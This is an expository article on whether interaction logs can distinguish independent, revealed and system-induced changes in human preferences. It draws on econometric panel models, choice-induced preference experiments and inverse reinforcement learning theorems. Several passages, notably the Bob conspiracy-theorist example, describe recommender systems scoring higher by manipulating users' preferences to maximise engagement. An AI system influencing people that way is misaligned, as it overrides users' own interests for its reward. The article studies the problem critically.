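# Identifiability of changing human preferences from interaction data

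## What would it mean to tell the three kinds of change apart?

Recommender systems, online shops and chat assistants record what they showed people and what those people chose. These choices often drift over months. In statistics, the reason for the drift is called identifiable if unlimited records of this kind would be enough to determine it. Establishing whether it is identifiable is harder than usual because the system uses each person's past behavior to choose what to show them next, so it may have caused the drift that it records.

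Mara, an imaginary subscriber to a streaming service, plays a crime drama about one time in three in January and a comedy the rest of the time. From February the service puts crime dramas at the top of her screen, and by the end of June she plays them two times in three. Her tastes may have changed for reasons unrelated to the service. Perhaps her sister lent her some detective novels, and she would have looked for crime dramas on any service. Or her tastes may have stayed the same, and perhaps she had hardly come across a crime drama worth watching until February. Or months of promotion may have given her a liking for crime dramas that she would not otherwise have had. A combination of these would also fit her viewing history.

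### Preferences, slates and choices

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) provides notation for comparing these stories precisely. At step t, the service presents an exposure s_t, here a slate of titles, and Mara picks one of them, x_t. Her pick depends on her preference state u_t, which is what she would favour among the options at that time. This state is hidden and may change. Both u_t and each title x are lists of numbers over the same features (how dark, how funny, how long), and the value of a title to her is the weighted sum u_t·x. The service's policy, π, is its rule for choosing the next slate based on the slates and picks so far.

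The choice rule turns a preference state and a slate into probabilities of picking each title. The usual one is the conditional logit, which goes back to McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*:

P(x_t = x | s_t, u_t) = exp(β u_t·x) / [sum over all titles y in s_t of exp(β u_t·y)]

The number β sets how closely Mara's picks follow her values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a very large β she almost always picks the title she values most on the slate. When β = 1 and the slate has one crime drama and one comedy, she picks the crime drama about 73% of the time if it is worth one unit more to her than the comedy, and half the time if the two are worth the same.

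A known weakness of this formula is that the odds between two titles do not depend on what else is on the slate. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called this property, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, quite unrealistic in many choice situations and proposed a model without it. The weakness matters for Mara because promotion often means filling the screen with similar things. Suppose she is indifferent between the genres, and the slate holds three near-identical crime dramas and one comedy. The conditional logit predicts that she will choose crime 75% of the time. If she thinks of the three dramas as one option, she will choose crime 50% of the time. If the log shows 60%, an analyst using the logit concludes that she likes crime less than before, while an analyst who treats the three dramas as one option concludes that she likes it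 more.

The remaining component is the transition law, P(u_{t+1} | u_t, s_t), which gives the probability of the next preference state given the current one and the exposure. If this probability does not depend on s_t, nothing the service shows Mara can change her preferences. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, so the law may also need to include the pick x_t. Carroll and colleagues (2022) include u_t in a larger internal state. Their simulated users also form expectations about future slates, and drift towards tastes that those slates will satisfy.

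Mara's interaction log is the sequence s_0, x_0, s_1, x_1 and so on. The service can also look up its own policy, at least in principle. The log doesn't record u_t, the sister's novels, or how Mara's spring would have gone with a different home screen. Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated people because nobody has a real person's true preferences to check an estimate against.

### When more data would not help

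We can fail to learn something from a log for two different reasons. One is having too little data, which collecting more can fix. If Mara picks crime in 73 of 100 two-title slates, the standard error on that share is about 4.4 percentage points. With 10,000 slates and an unchanged taste, it falls to about 0.4.

More slates cannot fix the other failure. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate both β and the gap in value between the two titles. A gap of 1 with β = 1 gives a crime share of 73%, and so does a gap of 0.5 with β = 2. The first describes a stronger taste that she acts on erratically, and the second a milder taste that she acts on consistently. But doubling β while halving every value leaves every choice probability on every slate unchanged, so her choices cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Models that give the data the same probability distribution are called observationally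 equivalent.

Dufour and Hsiao (2006) give the standard definitions of identifiability, though the word has other uses, and *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2019) lists over two dozen terms for kinds of identification in econometrics. A model is identifiable if no two distinct settings of its parameters are observationally equivalent. A function of the parameters is identifiable if all observationally equivalent settings agree on its value. The second definition is more useful here because a function of the parameters can be identifiable even when the model is not. In the example, β and the gap are not separately identifiable, but their product is, and so is the fact that Mara ranks crime above comedy. Similarly, we can identify how much of her drift the service caused if every model that fits the log implies the same amount, even if we can't recover all her preferences.

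"Unlimited data" also needs a careful definition when preferences change. Mara makes only a handful of picks in the week of 10 March, and waiting longer yields no more picks from that week's u_t. So the thought experiment usually involves an unlimited number of people instead, all assumed to follow the same choice rule and transition law, an assumption that does not come from the log.

The problem also arises outside toy examples. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that several different beliefs about a user's preferences may produce exactly the same distribution over choices, so the correct one might be unidentifiable. They report that this caused no trouble in their experiments, which they attribute to restricting the beliefs to a particular mathematical form. That is reassuring about their simulation, but with real users, such a restriction selects one of several answers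 that fit the data, and someone has to justify it.

### Defining the three kinds

Independent change is a change in the preference state that would have happened whatever the system did. The detective novels are an example, as are changes caused by age, illness, new friends or the end of winter.

Revelation is a change in what someone knows about preferences that stayed fixed. It comes in two forms, depending on who learns. When the observer learns, Mara does not change. The service started by guessing that she preferred comedies, showed her little else, and corrected its estimate of u_t once crime dramas entered the slates. Both u_t and her choice rule are the same as they were in January.

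The case where Mara herself learns is harder to model. She had never tried a Scandinavian crime series and expected to find it dreary, but in March she discovered that she loves them. She would have enjoyed one in January, so in that sense her taste was already there, but she now chooses differently from an identical slate. The conditional logit above can't represent this because it assumes she knows u_t when she chooses. To represent this kind of learning, the model needs another hidden quantity, her belief about how much she would like the things she has not tried, and her picks must depend on that belief.

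Researchers differ on whether to model beliefs separately from preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give the person a preference state and a distinct belief state about the world. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a single "cognitive state" that holds whatever affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They grant that it seems strange to call a change of belief a change in what someone values, and they have similar doubts about satiation (after four crime dramas in a weekend, Mara may want to watch anything else). Their practical defence is that existing methods for learning preferences from behaviour do not separate these factors, and they informally define a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would output when applied to that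 person now. This definition makes a change in preference very hard to distinguish from a change in the appearance of preference, because it equates a preference with an estimator's output.

Induced change is the difference between the preference state under the system's policy and the preference state under a stated baseline policy. In a toy transition law, Mara's gap (the value of a crime drama minus that of a comedy) starts at −0.7, rises by 0.02 a week for her own reasons, and rises by a further 0.05 in every week when crime leads her screen. After 20 weeks of constant promotion, the gap has risen by 1.4, to +0.7. With β = 1 and one title of each genre on the slate, her crime share has gone from 33% to 67%, which is the drift in the story. If the service had never put crime on top, the gap would have ended at −0.3 and the share at 43%. Relative to that baseline, the induced change is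 1.0, and the remaining 0.4 is independent.

So induced change is the difference between two possible histories, and Mara lives at most one of them. Subtracting her January state from her June state gives 1.4, which is how much she changed between those months, not the induced change.

The sum works only because the toy law is additive. If promotion affects only people whose interest is already growing, the novels and the home screen produce the change jointly, and there is no unique way to divide it between them. The contrast between the two policies still has a definite value, which is a good reason to define induced change as that contrast rather than as a share of the total.

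### The baseline

The size of the induced change depends on the baseline. Suppose the comparison is a service that recommends at random and happens to lead with crime in 4 of the 20 weeks. The gap then rises by 0.6 under the baseline, and the induced change is 0.8 instead of 1.0. The remaining 0.2 still came from exposures, so it is not independent change, but it now counts as part of the baseline. Two analysts who agreed on every fact about Mara, including the exact transition law, could therefore correctly report 1.0 and 0.8 because they chose different baselines.

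Somebody has to choose the baseline, because no log contains the right one, and the candidates in the literature differ a good deal. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender, and also tries the person's initial preferences as a cruder reference point. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues compares a policy with one that always takes a "no-operation" action, and defines the policy as influencing the person if the two give different probability distributions over the whole path of cognitive states. The paper acknowledges that this inaction policy is difficult to specify in practice. On a streaming service, doing nothing might mean showing an empty screen, listing the catalogue alphabetically or running last year's algorithm, and each would lead Mara to different preferences.

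Kanwal and Tran build the baseline into a rule for what a system may do. They measure the distance between the expected preference states under the system's policy and under the baseline at each step, and require that it stay below a ceiling at every step and within a total budget over the whole period. They leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget as modelling decisions, but suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. Because the rule compares expected states, a policy that pushed half its users one unit towards crime and the other half one unit towards comedy would leave the average where it was and pass the test. The comparison of whole distributions in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues would detect the change.

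An induced preference is still a real preference. If promotion gave Mara her liking for crime dramas, she likes them now, and she will enjoy Friday's episode as much as someone who came to the genre alone. Induced change is also not bad in itself, since teachers induce it too. Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, based partly on how the change came about and on what people want for their own preferences, neither of which is contained in a path of u_t over time.

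Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples that have identical states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. In one, a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he does not want beforehand but approves of afterwards. In the other, a system can nudge Diana off the couch to exercise, which she does not want while tired but approves of once energised. Most readers will object to the first and have some sympathy for the second, so even a complete and correct account of who changed whom would not settle whether the change was acceptable.

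### What a designer needs it for

How a designer should respond to Mara's drift depends on its cause. If her tastes changed on their own, the service should follow them. If the service has only just detected tastes she already had, it may have missed others, so it should probably show her more variety. If the service caused the change, someone should ask whether she, or anyone, wanted that.

The usual metrics give designers no reason to tell the kinds of change apart. Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out that engagement metrics attach no separate value to a shift in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged. Worse, a system that optimises over a long horizon can score higher by overwriting them. In the Bob example, doing nothing scores 10 points a step under his original preferences. The first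 dose of conspiracy content loses 100 points, but every later dose gains 100 because it is scored by Bob's changed preferences. Over three steps, influencing Bob scores 100 points in total, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

The formal setting behind that example is the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary Markov decision process has a state, actions that change the state, and one fixed reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which the system's actions can also change, and gives each θ its own reward function, so the value of an event can depend on which θ is used to evaluate it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system might pursue in this setting and find that each either risks rewarding undesirable influence or is so cautious that doing nothing may be the only option left.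 They assume that the reward functions and their dynamics are known. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion because the difficulty remains even with full knowledge, and for their purpose they are right. But someone with only Mara's log would have to infer those dynamics. An appendix sketches how to learn them from trajectories that include the cognitive states, which an interaction log does not contain. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 method does infer hidden preferences from slates and choices alone, but they had to assume that they already knew the choice rule.

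## Why can the same choices fit all three explanations?

An analyst who knows the exact choice rule and has data on an unlimited number of users can still be unable to tell why those users chose as they did. This can happen even on a service with only two genres, A and B. Each user picks one genre a day, half of the first picks are A, and from the second day the service promotes whichever genre the user picked the day before.

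### Three stories behind one log

In the fixed-taste explanation, users' preferences never change. Half the users pick A with probability 0.9 every day, the other half pick it with probability 0.1, and promotion affects neither group. The service doesn't know which kind of user it has, so it learns from the user's picks. After one A, the chance that the next pick is also A is 0.82, and after two it is 0.89. The forecast rises although the user's preferences stay the same, which makes this a case of revelation.

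In the drifting-taste story, each user always picks their current favourite. Every night the favourite switches with probability 0.18, for reasons unrelated to the service (independent change).

In the promotion story, which is an example of induced change, users have no lasting tastes. Each day a user comes to prefer the promoted genre with probability 0.82 and the other genre with probability 0.18, and she picks the one she prefers.

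All three explanations give the same probabilities for two days of choices. A user with fixed tastes repeats her first pick with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A user with drifting tastes repeats it if her favourite stays the same overnight, which has probability 0.82. In the promotion explanation, the promoted genre is yesterday's pick, so the user repeats her pick when she follows the promotion, which also has probability 0.82. In each case, AA and BB each have probability 0.41, and AB and BA each have probability 0.09.

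A third day of choices distinguishes the fixed-taste explanation from the other two. A user who picks A with probability 0.9 produces the sequence AAB with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and one who picks A with probability 0.1 produces it with probability 0.009, for an average of 0.045. ABA has the same average because the order of the factors doesn't matter. In the other two explanations, ABA is much rarer than AAB because it involves two switches instead of one.

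| | Fixed tastes | Drifting tastes | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same genre on days 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| AAB over three days | 0.0450 | 0.0738 | 0.0738 |
| ABA over three days | 0.0450 | 0.0162 | 0.0162 |
| Picks A when a coin toss has put A on top | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

With 1,000 users, the analyst would expect about 45 ABA histories under fixed tastes and about 16 under either alternative, so the difference is easy to see.

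But observing more days can never distinguish drifting tastes from promotion, because both explanations give a history of n days with k switches the same probability, 0.5 × 0.18^k × 0.82^(n−1−k). Adding the record of promotions to the log doesn't help, since the promoted genre is always the previous day's pick, which the analyst already has.

An experiment does separate them. Suppose the service tosses a coin each day to decide which genre to promote. When the coin puts A on top, users pick A half the time if their tastes are fixed or drifting, and 82% of the time in the promotion story. (This shows that promotion changes picks. Users who clicked on the top title without liking it any better would produce the same 82%.)

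The coin toss can also serve as the baseline policy for measuring induced change. Take the users whose first pick was A. Under the service's own policy, 82% of them prefer A on the second day in both the drifting-taste and promotion stories. Under the coin toss, that share stays at 82% if tastes drift and falls to 50% if users follow the promotion. The induced change is therefore 0 in the first story and 32 percentage points in the second, even though both stories give the log the same distribution. A population with some users of each kind would also produce this log, with an induced change between these values. So the induced change is not identifiable from the log.

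### Heterogeneity and state dependence

Economists face this problem when they study employment. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguished two reasons. Working may change a person's skills, preferences or constraints, so that an otherwise identical person who had not worked would now behave differently. He called this true state dependence. Alternatively, people may differ in lasting ways that the analyst doesn't observe, and last year's job only reflects those differences. He called the resulting pattern spurious state dependence.

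The distinction matters for policy. A temporary jobs programme has lasting benefits if a spell of unemployment itself makes later unemployment more likely, but the benefits end with the programme if people only differ in how prone they are to unemployment. Similarly, a streaming service may or may not be able to undo a drift in viewing by changing what it promotes, depending on what caused the drift.

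Heckman illustrated these cases with people drawing red and black balls from urns, where a red ball means that they work that year. In his simplest scheme, everyone has the same urn and puts each ball back, so past draws don't help predict future ones. If people have different urns and still put the balls back, past draws help predict future ones, but only because they show which urn someone has, as in the fixed-taste story. If everyone starts with the same urn and each red draw adds more red balls, past outcomes change future ones. The promotion story is similar, except that a pick affects later picks through the service, which responds by promoting that genre. In the last scheme, someone replaces part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, whatever the outcome, so past draws become less useful for predicting future ones as time passes. The same happens when tastes drift.

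A simple regression does not separate these explanations. If the analyst pools all users in the fixed-taste story and regresses today's pick on yesterday's, the coefficient is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, even though yesterday's pick affects no one. Heckman noted that giving each person a separate intercept avoids this bias when each person's history is long enough. With only a few picks per person, errors in estimating the intercepts generally bias the common coefficient in nonlinear choice models, and adding more people does not remove the bias. Econometricians call this the incidental parameter problem.

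### Testing whether order matters

Comparing AAB with ABA is one case of a more general test. If each user has a fixed probability of picking A, and her picks are independent given that probability, the chance of a history depends only on how many As it contains. Statisticians call such sequences exchangeable. To test for this, an analyst groups people by their number of As and checks whether all orders within a group are equally common. If promotion can affect picks, the analyst should compare only orders that differ by swapping picks between days with the same promotion.

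Heckman's data allow a version of this test. He recorded whether 332 white married women, aged 30 to 44 in 1968, did any paid work in each year from 1968 to 1970. Of those who worked in exactly one year, 12 worked only in the first, 4 only in the second and 16 only in the third. Of those who worked in exactly two years, 24 worked in the first two, 20 in the last two, and 5 in the first and third. Under exchangeability, the three counts in each group should differ only by chance. A chi-squared test gives 19.3 with 4 degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand samples if exchangeability held. So the data do not fit a model in which each woman has a fixed probability of working and each year is an independent draw.

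Using his full model, Heckman found that working in one year had only a weak effect on whether these women worked in the next, although their choices could easily suggest a stronger one. Most of the women were of childbearing age, and their reasons to work or stay at home changed from year to year. He estimated that the unobserved influences on married women's employment drifted over time, so the link between two years weakened as the gap between them grew.

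For women aged 45 to 59, the results are reversed. The same chi-squared test does not reject exchangeability (p is about 0.13), partly because only 33 of the 198 women changed status, but Heckman found with his model that past work did matter. With three years of data, the order of the choices alone was not enough to separate the effect of past work from that of drifting influences, so he had to assume that the unobserved influences were jointly normal, and he also used information such as education, family income and the number of children.

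de Paula and Tamer (2026), in *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes*, state the limitation directly. Their panel model assumes that each person has a stable type, that her choices are independent draws given that type and the current conditions, and that nobody sets those conditions in response to her type or her past choices. Rejecting exchangeability rejects this combination of assumptions, but it doesn't distinguish state dependence from serially correlated shocks or changing types. A recommender breaks the last assumption by design, since it responds to past choices.

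Under the same assumptions, de Paula and Tamer show how to measure lasting differences between people using two periods of data. Their index is the variance of individual choice probabilities divided by the total variance of choices. It is 0 if everyone has the same probability and 1 if each person always repeats their own choice. In the two-genre example, the index is 0.64 in all three stories because they share the same two-day data. This value is correct for fixed tastes, but the true value for drifting tastes and promotion is 0, since everyone follows the same rule and people differ only in their current state.

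Even when types are stable, we can learn only a limited amount about them from a short log. Data from T periods determine only the first T moments of the distribution of choice probabilities (the average probability, the average squared probability, and so on). A population in which 32% always pick A, 32% always pick B and 36% toss a coin produces the same distribution of three-day choices as the 0.9-and-0.1 population. They first differ on day four, when the probability of AAAA is 0.343 in the first population and 0.328 in the second.

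Passing the exchangeability test does not show that tastes are fixed either. Suppose every user starts with an urn containing one A ball and one B ball, and makes each pick by drawing a ball and putting it back. The service promotes her last pick as before, and each promotion adds one ball of that genre. This is Pólya's urn, which is closely related to Heckman's scheme with added red balls. AAB has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and ABA has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. For histories of any length, all orders of the same picks are equally likely, although every pick after the first depends on what the service did. A population with fixed tastes, in which users' probabilities of picking A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, produces every history with exactly the same probability as the urn does.

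Independent change can also produce this log. De Paula and Tamer point out that, for any finite panel, one can draw a person's whole path of choices in advance and treat each step as fixed. They use this to show that random choice is observationally equivalent to predetermined choice unless one restricts how the paths behave. By the same construction, each user could pick her current favourite every day, with that favourite changing along her path for reasons of her own. So fixed tastes, drifting tastes and promotion can all produce the urn's log, whatever its length. In the two-genre example, three days were enough to reject fixed tastes, but no log can rule out independent change if tastes may drift in any way.

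### What four choices per person can recover

Econometricians have made progress by restricting the drift. The standard model is the dynamic panel logit:

P(A today) = exp(α + γy) / [1 + exp(α + γy)]

Here y is 1 if the person picked A yesterday and 0 otherwise, α is her lasting taste for A, and γ is the effect of yesterday's pick. α can differ between people in any way but stays fixed for each person, and the remaining randomness is independent from day to day.

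With four picks per person, an analyst can estimate γ without knowing anyone's α. Chamberlain made this argument in 1985, and Bartolucci and Nigro set it out in *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence*. It compares the histories AABB and ABAB, taking the first pick as given. In both, the remaining three picks are one A and two Bs, and two of them are made the day after an A and one the day after a B. A person's α therefore contributes the same factor to the probability of each history, and it cancels when we divide the probability of AABB by that of ABAB. The only remaining difference is that AABB contains a repeated A, so the ratio is e^γ, whatever the person's taste.

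For 10,000 users with fixed tastes, the method correctly gives γ = 0, because the expected counts of AABB and ABAB are both about 81 and their ratio is 1. Under drifting tastes or promotion, the expected counts are 605 for AABB and 29 for ABAB, and the method gives a γ of about 3.0.

This is a correct description of the promotion story, where yesterday's pick affects today's through the service. In the drifting-taste story, however, yesterday's pick has no effect on anything, and the estimate is still 3.0. The logit assumes there is no drift, so any drift in the data shows up in the estimate of γ. The method can separate lasting differences between people from dynamics, but it can't identify which kind of dynamics is present.

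Even the correct value of γ isn't enough to work out how much past choices matter in practice, because their effect also depends on a person's tastes. With γ = 3.0, picking A yesterday raises the chance of picking A today from 18% to 82% for someone with a mild taste for B, but only from 95% to almost 100% for someone who nearly always picks A. Aguirregabiria and Carro (2021) proved in *Identification of Average Marginal Effects in Fixed Effects Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that four periods are enough to recover the average effect without knowing the whole distribution of tastes, which a short panel does not identify.

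They explain that effect with a thought experiment in which firms are randomly assigned to be active or inactive in a market in one period, and the shares active in the next period are compared. The streaming service could do the same by making randomly chosen users watch A one day and the others watch B. In the promotion story, 82% of the first group and 18% of the second would pick A the next day, for an effect of 0.64. If tastes drift, being made to watch A would not change the next day's choice, so the true effect is 0. The formula would return 0.64 in both cases because it uses only the probabilities of choice histories, which are the same.

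Real services offer more than two options and vary them from day to day. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) extends the approach to any number of options and applies it to household soft drink purchases. Reordering a person's choices across periods leaves the total contribution of her lasting tastes unchanged, and the paper uses this to derive equations that don't contain those tastes. The method requires at least three periods after the initial one, and logit errors that are independent across periods and options. The logit form also reimposes the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

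They also require any other variables in the model, such as prices, to be strictly exogenous, meaning that past choices cannot affect their later values. This may be reasonable for the price of cola in a supermarket, but it is false for a home screen that changes with each pick.

In *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity in Dynamic Panel Logit Models*, Shin (2026) studies what happens without that requirement. The model has a fixed taste, an effect ρ of the last choice, and an effect β of a changing variable that I will call promotion.

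Promotion on a given day may depend on the previous day's promotion and pick. The rule for this can differ between people, and the analyst doesn't know it. Four picks per person are still enough to identify ρ, but the conditioning method that cancels out tastes cannot recover β, however long the log is.

To cancel both the unknown taste and the unknown promotion rule, the analyst can only compare histories that have the same count of each combination of promotion, pick and next promotion. These histories all have the same number of days on which the user picked A while the service was promoting it. The conditional likelihood could provide information about β only through differences in that number, so it can't be used to estimate β.

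Shin also uses a simplified model, with a two-valued variable and no direct effect of the last choice, to argue that the failure is not limited to this method. In that model, identifying β requires a further restriction, either on how the variable responds to past choices or on the starting conditions. A service that can look up its own promotion rule avoids part of this difficulty. But Shin assumes that every promotion has some chance of following every history, and a service that always promotes the last pick violates that assumption.

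### Rating, choosing and rating again

Psychologists encountered a version of this problem in experiments designed to show that choosing changes preferences. In the free-choice design, which goes back to *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956), people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall. Psychologists call the resulting gap the spread, and for decades they read it as evidence that people persuade themselves to like what they chose.

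In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen (2010) proved that the design can produce a spread even when preferences do not change, if ratings measure preferences imperfectly and preferences partly guide choices.

Suppose Mara always values one poster at 6 and another at 4, but each rating she gives is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. A quarter of the time, her first ratings are both 5, and the experimenter selects the pair as an apparent tie. Mara then chooses the poster she values at 6. Her second ratings are also noisy, but they average 6 and 4. On average, the chosen poster has gained a point and the rejected one has lost a point, for a spread of 2. If she chooses the better poster only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, still well above zero.

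Her choice revealed a preference between the posters that her first ratings did not show. Sorting the posters into chosen and rejected therefore adds information about her fixed preferences, which the second ratings also reflect. An analyst who compares only the two sets of ratings will mistake this existing preference for a change caused by choosing.

One correction is to add a control group that rates the items twice before choosing. Its choices cannot have affected either set of ratings, so any spread in this group is an artefact. In the poster example, that spread would also be 1.2. Chen and Risen found such a spread in their experiments. Subtracting the control group's spread from the usual group's gives an imperfect estimate of the real effect. The control group chooses right after the second rating, so a passing mood can influence both, which would inflate the artefact and hide some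 real change.

Another correction is to make the choice uninformative. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, had people choose between holiday destinations they could not see, then told them which they had picked. Such a choice cannot reveal a preference, yet people later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had chosen.

In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined about forty studies whose designs avoid the artefact, and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. So choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat, though Chen and Risen were right that the original design could not show it. The later studies could show it because the experimenters controlled when people chose, or what their choices could reveal.

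## What do theorems on recovering rewards say when the reward may change?

The models so far assume that people pick whatever appeals to them today. But if Mara has noticed that tonight's pick determines what the service promotes tomorrow, she might play a crime drama partly to influence those promotions. Inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring someone's reward from their behaviour, covers such cases. Its theorems give the exact conditions under which behaviour determines a reward, but most assume that the reward stays the same.

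### Choosing with an eye on tomorrow

Mara is the agent in an ordinary Markov decision process. Each evening she faces a situation s, here the genre at the top of her screen, and picks an option a. She gets an immediate reward f(s,a), and tomorrow's situation is s' with probability T(s'|s,a). She values a reward tomorrow γ times as much as the same reward today. The function f replaces the preference state, since it describes what she would favour in each situation if her pick had no later consequences.

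Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that she picks option a in situation s with probability

p(a|s) = exp( [ f(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') − v(s) ] / λ )

where the sum runs over tomorrow's possible situations. The value v(s) is the total discounted reward she can expect from situation s onwards, including a small bonus for varied choices, and λ sets how noisy her picks are. With γ = 0 this is the conditional logit again, with β = 1/λ. (The literature calls p the agent's policy. Here that word stays with the service.)

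When she chooses between one crime drama and one comedy, the formula reduces to

λ × log-odds of crime = taste gap + γ × (value of tomorrow after crime − value of tomorrow after comedy)

The taste gap is the immediate reward of the crime drama minus that of the comedy. An analyst observes only the log-odds and has to get every other quantity in the equation from somewhere else.

### A stronger taste or steadier picks

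Suppose Mara ignores the future, so γ = 0, and her crime share rises from 2/3 in June to 4/5 in September. The log-odds double from log 2 = 0.693 to log 4 = 1.386. As with β earlier, we can infer only the ratio of her taste gap to λ from her picks. The gap may have doubled, or λ may have halved, perhaps because she used to choose with the children shouting and now chooses in a quiet room.

Researchers often treat the scale of a reward as a choice of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity representational and compare it to stating a sum in dollars or in cents. That is reasonable for a single reward, but comparing June with September requires the same unit on both dates, and her two crime shares can't show that the unit stayed the same.

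Data on more titles help a little in telling reduced noise from a stronger taste for crime. Halving the noise doubles every log-odds, so a 60:40 split between two comedies would move to 69:31, while a stronger taste for crime alone would leave it at 60:40. The extra data don't help if all her tastes doubled in strength at once, because that would change every split in the same way as halving the noise.

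Another kind of change adds the same amount to every reward. This alters none of Mara's choices, so a log of the titles she chose cannot show whether she has come to enjoy the whole service more or less. To detect this change, the analyst would at least need to see when she switches the service off.

### Every value function fits

Suppose Mara now cares about the future, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The service promotes whichever genre she picked the evening before, and she picks crime 80% of the time on either screen, so her log-odds of picking crime are 1.386. If she doesn't mind which screen she gets tomorrow, her taste gap is also 1.386. But if the crime screen has fewer adverts, it might be worth 1.54 more to her than the comedy screen, whatever she plays on it. Since 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.386, tomorrow's screen would then fully explain the 80%, and she would have no present preference for crime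 over comedy. If the crime screen were worth 3 more, the same 80% would mean that she prefers comedy by about 1.3 and picks crime to get the better screen tomorrow.

Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. Take any choice probabilities p that are all above zero, and assign any numbers v(s) to the situations. Then exactly one reward function makes p her optimal behaviour and v her true values:

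f(s,a) = λ log p(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

The first term scores an option higher the more often she picks it. The second subtracts the part of an option's appeal that comes from where it leads. The third is the same for every option in a situation, so it doesn't affect her pick there, but it makes her expected rewards add up to v.

The theorem assumes that the analyst has unlimited data and knows T, γ and λ. Even so, Mara's behaviour places no restriction on v. With n situations and k options there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice frequencies supply only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the frequencies in each situation sum to one. In Mara's case that leaves two free numbers, the harmless overall constant and how much more she values one screen than the other.

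Many methods assume the problem away. Cao and colleagues note that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular family of algorithms, in effect treats the value function as constant and so assumes that the person ignores the future. Such a method would give a taste gap of 1.386 for Mara whatever the adverts were doing.

In practice the analyst doesn't know the discount factor γ either. If the crime screen is worth 1.54 more, her 80% choice probability implies a taste gap of 1.386 at γ = 0, 0.62 at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 0.9. Economists call this model dynamic discrete choice, and Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, cite results from 1994 and 2002 that choice probabilities alone cannot identify the discount factor. Most empirical studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, but studies that estimate it often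 find lower values.

Hao and colleagues show that assumptions about the shape of the reward can narrow down what the reward is. They studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. One group of farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. For this group, the researchers assumed only that a crop's payoff does not fall when the market makes it more profitable, and found that the discount factor must lie between 0.681 and 0.848. They used a stationary model, which does not allow payoffs to drift over the years.

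A change in patience could also explain an apparent drift in preferences. If Mara has no taste for crime but learns in July that her picks affect what appears on her screen, her effective γ might go from 0 to 0.9. Her crime share would then rise from 50% to 80%, even though her rewards stayed the same.

### A reward that may differ every evening

Cao and colleagues also consider a person with a fixed number of steps, T, and a reward that may depend on the date. The formula becomes

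f(t,s,a) = λ log p_t(a|s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(t+1,s') + v(t,s)

where p_t gives her choice probabilities at step t. The values after the last step equal a known terminal reward, but the analyst can fill in all the earlier ones freely. With two screens and 30 evenings, the number of free values goes from 2 to 60.

This version assumes that Mara foresees how her tastes will change, which people often don't, because her value for tomorrow depends on tomorrow's reward. Assuming instead that she plans each evening as if her current tastes will last does not help the analyst, because Theorem 1 then applies to each evening separately and each still has its own arbitrary v.

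The results are very different if the reward is constant over time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) analyses this case for finite horizons when the next situation after each choice is certain. Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions in their Theorem 4, proving that, under two conditions, the choice probabilities at every step determine the reward up to a single constant.

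To see why a constant reward helps so much, suppose Mara will cancel her subscription after 30 evenings. She picks crime with probability 80% on each of the first 29 evenings and 50% on the last, whichever screen she is on. No screen follows the last evening, so the 50% shows that she has no immediate taste for crime. If her reward is the same every evening, she had no taste for it earlier either, and the 80% must have come from a crime screen being worth 1.54 more. The change in her behaviour identifies the reward because there is only one way a fixed reward could produce it.

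But if her reward may depend on the date, she could instead have had a taste gap of 1.386 for 29 evenings and none on the 30th. Both explanations give every sequence of picks the same probability.

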